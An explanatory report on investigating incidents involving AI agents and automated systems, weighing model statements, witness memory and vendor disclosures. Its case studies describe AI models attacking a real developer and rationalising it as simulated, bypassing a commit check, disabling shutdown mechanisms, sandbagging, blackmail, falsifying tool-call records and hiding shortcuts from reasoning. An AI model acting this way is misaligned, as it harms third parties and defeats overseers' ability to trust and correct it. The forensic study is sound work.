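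The first tool's output can contain fabrications and is often ambiguous. It described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", which could fit a model making excuses or one sincerely explaining why it thought it was in a simulation. An investigator cannot turn the 19% into a likelihood ratio without knowing how often the tool gives the same result for a model that has no doubts. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own.

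### The October replays

The UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, let a second team test the same model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", though the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

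Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute started with the compacted summary the model would have been using just before it submitted the code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that an attack would have real consequences. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with simulated tools.

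After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which implies a true rate of at least 89% at 95% confidence. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

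The edited summary still listed the malicious code submission among the next steps, so the model was reading contradictory notes. This feature of the design may have made the model look worse. It may also explain why a single line stopped the upload in Anthropic's experiment when 16 clarifications had no effect here. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, while the institute's clarifications were scattered through the summary of an attack already under way.

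The quality of the model's arguments is separate evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that it was in a simulation, although 2026 was the correct year. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

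All the invalid arguments found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction. Some of those may have been missed, because bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook, but Mythos 5 also made more of the errors that were found than less capable Claude models did.

As the attack went on, the model also said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, which went against the evidence. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, assess the tool outputs from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. It found that the outputs counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

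Mythos 5 was the extreme case, but six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside the institute's. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic concluded the model engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty, including creating fake identities. Those identities show that Mythos 5 deceived somebody, but they are weaker evidence that it knew its target was a person, because tricking a simulated maintainer could be a legitimate move in a hacking exercise. The two analyses are also not independent, because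 both teams worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other.

### When alarming behaviour has an innocent cause

The opposite mistake is to assume that every bad action comes from bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for "model forensics", the investigation of why a model did something concerning, and reviews ten cases in which a closer look suggested a less sinister cause.

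In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic among the real ones. The model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore, though its behaviour looked like deception. In another case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once their instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. In a third, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a test because it interpreted a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

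The review collected cases with benign explanations, so it does not show how common such explanations are. Some of these explanations are only partly reassuring. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs of one test. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed a sentence telling it to consider what its situation meant for its goals, but the remaining 18% still needs explaining. The review also counts as benign an "overzealous drive" to finish tasks in Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic cites reckless actions by the same model as earlier examples of misalignment. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a model that does harm because it will not give up on its task.

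The review's more useful contribution is how researchers tested the explanations. If a model has misunderstood its instructions, clarifying them should change what it does. Clarification changed the model's behavior in the shutdown case, but not when the institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes a study of Kimi K2 Thinking that applies this approach to a milder offence. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many errors of the kind the check looks for, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check, which it did in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included complaints that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

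The researchers tested whether this stated reason was the real one. Kimi used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as they would expect if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised against fixing the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. They concluded that the behaviour was deliberate.

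They then tested for concealment by letting Kimi choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose a narrow review more often after using one than after doing the job properly. Kimi did not, and the researchers concluded that it was lazy but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledge that Kimi may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice. A model can also knowingly break a rule without hiding it, so the absence of concealment is only weak evidence that it did not break the rule knowingly. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents.

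### How training can spoil the evidence

The Kimi study began with a remark in the chain of thought, but training can make such remarks rarer without changing the behaviour. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. The share of its shortcuts that go unmentioned might then rise, for example, from 10% to 40%.

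If a model that takes no shortcut never mentions taking one, then before the penalty, finding no mention of a shortcut would have divided the odds that the model had taken one by ten (1 / 0.1). Afterwards, it would have divided them by only 2.5 (1 / 0.4). Reasoning with no mention of a shortcut would be more common but weaker evidence that the model had not taken one, and an outsider could not tell from the transcript that anything had changed. Investigators should therefore ask the vendor whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

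Training can also make a model repeat a statement out of habit. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and it was right that they were. If a model writes "this is a simulation" almost regardless of what it sees, the statement is weak evidence about any particular case.

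Other training may reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that had more training on respecting boundaries, such as tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the version with the extra training averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1.

### Separating a mistake from a knowing violation

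*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. It is misalignment if the system knew that the action went against the user's intent and proceeded anyway. The two explanations predict different results in several tests:

| Test | If it was a mistake | If it was a knowing violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the supposed misunderstanding | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues, perhaps with a new excuse |
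| Ask a fresh instance to judge the same action | It often approves | It usually disapproves |
| Check the direction of the errors | They fall on both sides | They favour carrying on |
| Vary the chance of detection | Little changes | The model may behave better or hide more when watched |

The evidence on whether Mythos 5 knowingly did something wrong is mixed. It acknowledged possible harm around the time it chose its plan, and its errors favoured carrying on, which both suggest a knowing violation. But a direct statement that the host was real kept it from taking its original route, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. A model that reasons this way may fail to realise that it is doing harm because it would then have to stop.

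Repeating one experiment many times cannot settle whether the model knew it was committing a violation. All 25 of the institute's fully clarified runs used the same edited summary, which still listed the attack among its next steps. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that this listing would have kept even an honestly mistaken model attacking. The likelihood ratio in favour of a knowing violation then cannot exceed 1 / 0.1 = 10, whether she has 25 runs or 25,000. A different experiment without this flaw would be more useful than further repetitions.

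The institute ran one such experiment with 100 simulated hacking challenges that had different scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as the difficulty of opening an account, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. These explanations are again the models' own, but an investigator can test them by removing the obstacles and checking whether attacks increase.

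The answer determines which kind of repair will work. An explicit note from the operator was enough to keep Opus 4.7 away from the real company. Reminders to Mythos 5 lost more than half their effect within three turns. Its operators would therefore need controls that work whatever the model concludes about its surroundings, such as cutting off its internet access.

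## What people remember and report

The people around an AI system can report facts missing from both its logs and its own statements, such as what a screen showed or how an operator understood an instruction. Psychologists have measured several kinds of error in such accounts, and most of these errors occur in honest people.

### From the event to the answer

Witnesses can report only what they noticed. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked 192 people to count the passes in a basketball video. A person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked among the players, and 46% of the viewers missed it. Someone who supervises an agent while doing other work may therefore say in good faith that no warning appeared, even if one did.

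Later information can replace or add to what a witness noticed. Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car stopping at either a stop sign or a yield sign. A questionnaire then mentioned one of the signs in passing. When the students had to choose between the two slides, 75% were right if the questionnaire had named the correct sign and 41% if it had named the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%. In another experiment, the false detail reduced accuracy more when it came just before a delayed test than when it came right after the slides.

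Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985) doubted that the false detail had erased the original memory. Some students might never have noticed the sign and accepted the questionnaire's version. In their experiments, they asked misled people to choose between the original item and a new one, leaving out the false suggestion. These people were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people who had not been misled. An investigator who suspects contamination can likewise leave the suspect detail out of the possible answers.

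The wording of a question can also change the answer. Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, which the film had not shown. Of the 50 students who had heard "smashed", 16 said they had, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Asking an operator when the agent "went rogue" could distort the answer in the same way.

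Knowing how events turned out distorts judgments about what people could have foreseen. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and most of the effect remained.

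Hindsight affects the investigator as much as the witness. Anyone who knows about the attack on Hugging Face will tend to think OpenAI's on-call staff were careless when they saw no need to stop a suspicious run two weeks earlier. A fairer test is to show the original alert to engineers with similar experience, without telling them the outcome, and ask what they would have done.

Witnesses may have something to lose. An operator who fears dismissal may lie or leave out a crucial detail. A statement that damages the speaker is usually stronger evidence than one that helps them, because fewer people would invent it.

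### What confidence is worth

Investigators often trust a witness who sounds sure. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, John Wixted and Gary Wells (2017) reviewed studies of witnesses trying to pick a culprit from a police lineup. They showed that this trust is reasonable under narrow conditions: the lineup has a single suspect who does not stand out, the administrator does not know which person is the suspect, and the witness is warned that the culprit might be absent and states their confidence on the spot.

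In a first test under these conditions, highly confident witnesses who picked the suspect were right more than 95% of the time on average. That figure assumes that half the lineups contain the culprit. If only a fifth do, the same witnesses would be right about 83% of the time.

Confidence expressed later is much less informative. Brandon Garrett studied 161 US cases in which witnesses identified the wrong person, who was convicted and later cleared by DNA tests. In 57% of the cases, the trial records showed that a witness who was certain at trial had been unsure at first. Repeated questioning, or a remark that the witness chose the right person, can raise confidence without improving memory.

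Other researchers have challenged even the narrow claim. James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer (2019) argued that an average over many witnesses is a risky guide to one witness. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) found that poor viewing conditions can make highly confident identifications less accurate even when the lineup is fair. Picking out a face is also a narrower task than describing how an agent deleted a database. An investigator should write down how sure each person is at the first interview, and give little weight to certainty that appears later.

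### Interviewing before anyone reads the log

The first interview should take place as early as possible, while the witness remembers more and has read fewer messages about the incident. The witness can still absorb false information afterwards, and Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich (2009) found that recalling an event could make people more likely to do so. The investigator therefore needs a full record of the first account, preferably a recording.

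Witnesses should speak to the investigator before they speak to each other. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed pairs of people different versions of a video, each with details the other lacked, but led them to think they had watched the same one. After discussing it, 71% reported at least one detail they could have learned only from their partner. If two engineers have compared notes, their matching accounts may be little stronger as evidence than a single account.

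The interviewer should first ask the witness to describe everything that happened, then ask specific questions, and show her the logs only at the end. If she first reads in the logs that the agent sent a command at 14:02, she may then remember seeing it at 14:02, and her agreement is no longer independent evidence that the log is correct.

Holding back records also helps expose lies. In a study by Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006), 82 Swedish police trainees each questioned a person who either had or had not stolen a wallet in a staged theft. Trainees who had learned to ask about the evidence before revealing it judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the other trainees. A guilty suspect who does not know what evidence the investigator has is more likely to contradict it.

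Once the witness has given her first account, the investigator should show her the logs and ask about every difference between the two. She may recognise that an entry comes from a test or that a clock was wrong. The investigator should record her answers separately from the first account, so that later readers can see what she said before the logs could influence her.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

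The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been difficult to avoid in any driving mode, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. Moir, who had not witnessed the crash, relied on the car's video and repeated the operator's statement that the crash was like a flash.

The video was misleading about how visible Herzberg was. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that she appears in the recording only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle. He could see her from 637 feet away, which the car would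 have covered in about ten seconds at its speed before the crash. He knew that someone would be there, so the test overstates how soon an ordinary driver would notice a pedestrian. Still, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. Several records contradicted her. The inward-facing camera had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Streaming service records showed a television programme playing continuously on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

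Fortune (2019) reported as fact that she was watching a video. The streaming records show only that the programme was playing, and the phone's position in the console was out of the camera's view. In a later account, published by Wired in 2022, she had only been listening to the programme and had looked down at work messages on another phone. The camera footage is stronger evidence of where she looked than of what she saw. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

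Combining the camera with the car's data gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| About 2 | Herzberg becomes visible in the forward video |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
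| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Her description of a flash was therefore probably honest. Herzberg did appear suddenly to someone who had looked up one second before the impact. The mistake was to treat the remark as evidence of how visible Herzberg had been to a person watching the road.

The table also shows why "detected" needs a precise meaning. The system registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each switch discarded the history of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A headline saying that the car detected her more than five seconds before impact would be accurate but misleading about what the system had recognized.

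The operator made false statements about her phone use, but an investigator who then dismissed everything she said would have lost evidence about Uber. She and other operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber had not designed the system to allow for them. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's weak oversight of its operators and inadequate risk assessment had contributed.

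### Hundreds of people against one computer system

The opposite error occurred in Britain's Post Office scandal. The software involved, Horizon, was an ordinary accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999 in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

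One fault in Horizon shows how a truthful person's account could conflict with a computer record. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen stayed open after she confirmed the transfer, and each further press of Enter recorded another £8,000. Horizon recorded four transfers, totalling £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Each entry looked like a genuine transfer. Only the person at the counter knew that the screen had failed to close and that there had been one bag of cash.

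The number of prosecutions was a warning that Horizon might be faulty. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* gives an average of six convictions a year before Horizon and an increase of 766% afterwards, which would mean about 52 a year. If Horizon had been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, investigators should often have been able to find the money. A sudden rise in dishonesty among people who had run branches for years was less likely than a fault in the new software, and it needed better evidence than the software's own figures.

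In 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court ruled on whether Horizon was reliable. The questions, listed in a document from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, included whether bugs could cause false shortfalls and whether anyone could access branch accounts remotely. The judge, Peter Fraser, answered yes to both. He found that the original version of Horizon was not at all robust and that its 2010 replacement also had significant faults. Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied.

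*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the faults and the years they occurred. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's own records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence from both experts and ordinary witnesses. They were barristers for the subpostmasters, so they had a side in the dispute, but later events supported them. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament in 2024 quashed hundreds more.

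### The presumption that computers work

A change in the rules of evidence had made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in an English or Welsh criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, consulted on removing this requirement. The Post Office supported the change and, Computer Weekly reports, called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

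After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If the defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. A subpostmaster could rarely show this, because Fujitsu held the error records and she had no way of knowing what to ask for.

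People disagree about how much the presumption that computers work correctly is to blame. When it announced its review, the Ministry of Justice attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024) similarly argues that proper disclosure would have prevented the convictions. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers the presumption outdated and wants to shift the burden of proof. These positions overlap, because disclosure helps only if somebody has gathered the evidence, and a prosecutor who never has to prove that a system works has little reason to gather it.

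Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025 and proposed that the reform cover material that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It is unclear whether an AI agent's transcript would be covered. A tool-call record looks like a simple recording, but METR and Redwood's investigation found that agents had falsified some of these records.

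In February 2026, the peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, according to the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The minister, Alison Levitt, agreed that defendants faced an enormous obstacle but said that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because they handle phone messages and medical records every day. She saw a stronger case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

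Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and returned in March with a narrower one. It would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The debate then turned to instead changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Hansard, one peer objected that this would leave the presumption in place. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act in May 2026. Fraser, now an appeal judge, has said that courts will need flexibility because computer evidence keeps getting more complex.

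### When an account should outweigh a log

In Tempe, one witness with a great deal to lose gave an account that conflicted with evidence from a camera, a tablet and a streaming company's records. Those sources were unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. In the Horizon cases, the evidence against hundreds of people's accounts came from a single system controlled by their accuser.

The number of complaints matters most when the people making them have not influenced one another. Ten separate reports that an agent deleted the wrong folder are much stronger evidence than ten from users who all read about it on the same forum. Many subpostmasters reported that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having problems. This kept them from helping each other, but it also meant they had not copied their complaints. An investigator can check for copying by comparing the date of each complaint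 with the dates of the first news reports or online posts about the fault.

A system with an excellent record can still have a rare fault. If a bug affects one branch in a hundred, the other 99 will work normally, so their good results are only weak evidence against the bug. Investigators should compare the complaints with one another and look for a shared software version or sequence of steps.

An account deserves extra weight when it contains a testable detail that the log could not have captured. The subpostmaster in Dalmellington, for example, could describe a screen that would not close. An engineer could try to reproduce that fault, but would have nothing specific to test if the user said only that the computer must be wrong.

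Motive is harder to judge, because everyone accused of theft benefits from blaming the software. Their actions before they were accused are more revealing. Many subpostmasters called the Post Office's helpline to report shortfalls, and some paid the missing money themselves. A thief has little reason to draw attention to a shortfall. When reports like these accumulate, the investigator should stop judging the witnesses against the log and ask for the system's internal error records.

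## What vendors claim, disclose and withhold

A system's internal error records usually belong to the vendor, which may face damages, a recall or prosecution because of what they show. The vendor also decides which records to keep, writes the software that reads them and employs the people who can explain them. Investigators need the vendor's evidence, but they have to work out whether its claims reflect what it knows or only what it wants them to believe.

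### Sorting a vendor's statements

Raw data, such as a file copied from a car's computer, are the most useful thing a vendor can supply, because other experts can check them against records kept elsewhere. The vendor's interpretation of the data can change while the data stay the same, as when Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed.

A selective truth is accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. A week later, Tesla wrote that he had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel earlier in the drive. The NTSB's preliminary report added that those warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. A reader of Tesla's statement could easily have thought that Huang ignored them just before the crash.

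A vendor may also deny that data exist. Outsiders can rarely check such a denial, because they would need access to the vendor's servers.

An admission against interest is a statement that damages the vendor making it, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Such an admission is usually strong evidence, as it is when a witness makes one, but it can also serve the vendor. For example, a vendor accused of deliberately destroying evidence can benefit from admitting that it was careless, because carelessness is the lesser fault.

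### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while his Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

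The car's Autopilot computer packed its camera video and other data into one file, called a snapshot, and sent it to Tesla within minutes. Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers then confirmed receiving the file, and that the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

A month later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. According to trial testimony quoted in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Tesla then gave the police call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June the investigator took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted.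 The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.

Electrek presents all this as deliberate deception. The article is openly hostile to Tesla, and it dates Tesla's admission that it held the data to May 2025, although a court order from April already records the admission. The testimony it quotes is better evidence than its conclusions.

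Benavides's family sued in 2021. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software detected and planned. Tesla replied that it had no snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's explanation. Tesla's system normally lists an incoming snapshot under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks the files and stores them under a second number for the trip. Tesla searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

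In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the Highway Patrol had kept. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could start a software update and destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the crash data, marked for deletion, along with the server's confirmation that Tesla had received the data. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

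The confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the file mattered as much as the data, because the plaintiffs could not search those servers. It let them prove receipt from a device outside Tesla's control. When a vendor denies having data, an investigator should look for a similar confirmation on the device that sent it.

The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. In the plaintiffs' video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, that is about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the video showed he would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Both arguments could be right, because the driver and the car could each have failed to do something that would have prevented the crash.

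### A mistake or a cover-up?

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data that helped its case. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the server copy. Thadani and Siddiqui report that an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it.

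Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the dispute in April 2025, three months before the trial. She found insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and called its conduct a "negligent failure". She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs in recovering and testing the snapshot, but refused to declare Tesla the loser without a trial. That penalty required the plaintiffs to prove bad faith to what she called an exceptionally high standard, and they already had all the data in time to use it. Her ruling is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it may sound, because a judge who thought concealment fairly likely could still have reached the same result.

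Smith's argument that nobody hides helpful evidence is also weaker than it sounds. The data helped Tesla on McGee's inattention, but they also showed that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automated steering, and that the car never gave him an alert to take over immediately. But someone determined to hide the file would probably not have left it on Tesla's servers for six years.

Electrek later reported that a judge in a separate lawsuit found Tesla's claim that it could not locate certain records "not credible" and apparently a wilful or intentional misrepresentation. That finding makes concealment in the Benavides case somewhat more likely at the outset, but it does not show what anyone did with the file.

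In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, or about $243 million in all.

Nobody knows how much the missing data contributed to that figure. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions both the suggestions that data was deleted and Tesla's exaggeration of what Autopilot could do when it discusses the punitive damages. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), thought it might have mattered that the victims had never agreed to use the car. In its motion for a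 new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the data.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same, and that they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The appeal is pending.

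The same recovery method may not work again. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he would be unable to extract the data from a car that crashed today.

### What Cruise showed its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

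Cruise staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later wrote that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not disclosed any further movement. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

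Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash. Their reports came out in January 2024. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. It concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, because the plan was to rely on the video to show it.

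Under this explanation, both sides could be telling the truth about the meeting. Cruise may have started the full video, and the DMV may have seen only part of it. Officials could have avoided the dispute by asking for the video file and a written description of every movement the car made.

Cruise also omitted the dragging in ways that a bad connection cannot explain. It showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and it left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, attributed such failures to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive. The firm's criticisms carry more weight than that partial clearance because Cruise was paying for the investigation.

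In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission is hard to reconcile with a simple failure to communicate. Cruise admitted this in return for a deferred prosecution, which gave it a reason to accept the prosecutors' wording, but few companies would confess to obstruction if they had a good innocent explanation.

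Exponent's findings were less contentious. The car's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and its programmed response was to pull over instead of staying where it was. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. A vendor can apparently be more candid about why its machine failed than about what its managers did afterwards, so investigators should judge the two kinds of claim separately.

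### The terms on which OpenAI let METR in

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI voluntarily invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood, and its terms limited what they could find.

OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July 2026. OpenAI said the period started when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

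METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. METR answered that it had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks look for ways to cheat. This answer is well supported, but a report that covers the benchmark's contribution and omits that of OpenAI's training gives a lopsided picture of the cause, even if every sentence in it is correct. Besides training, the agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

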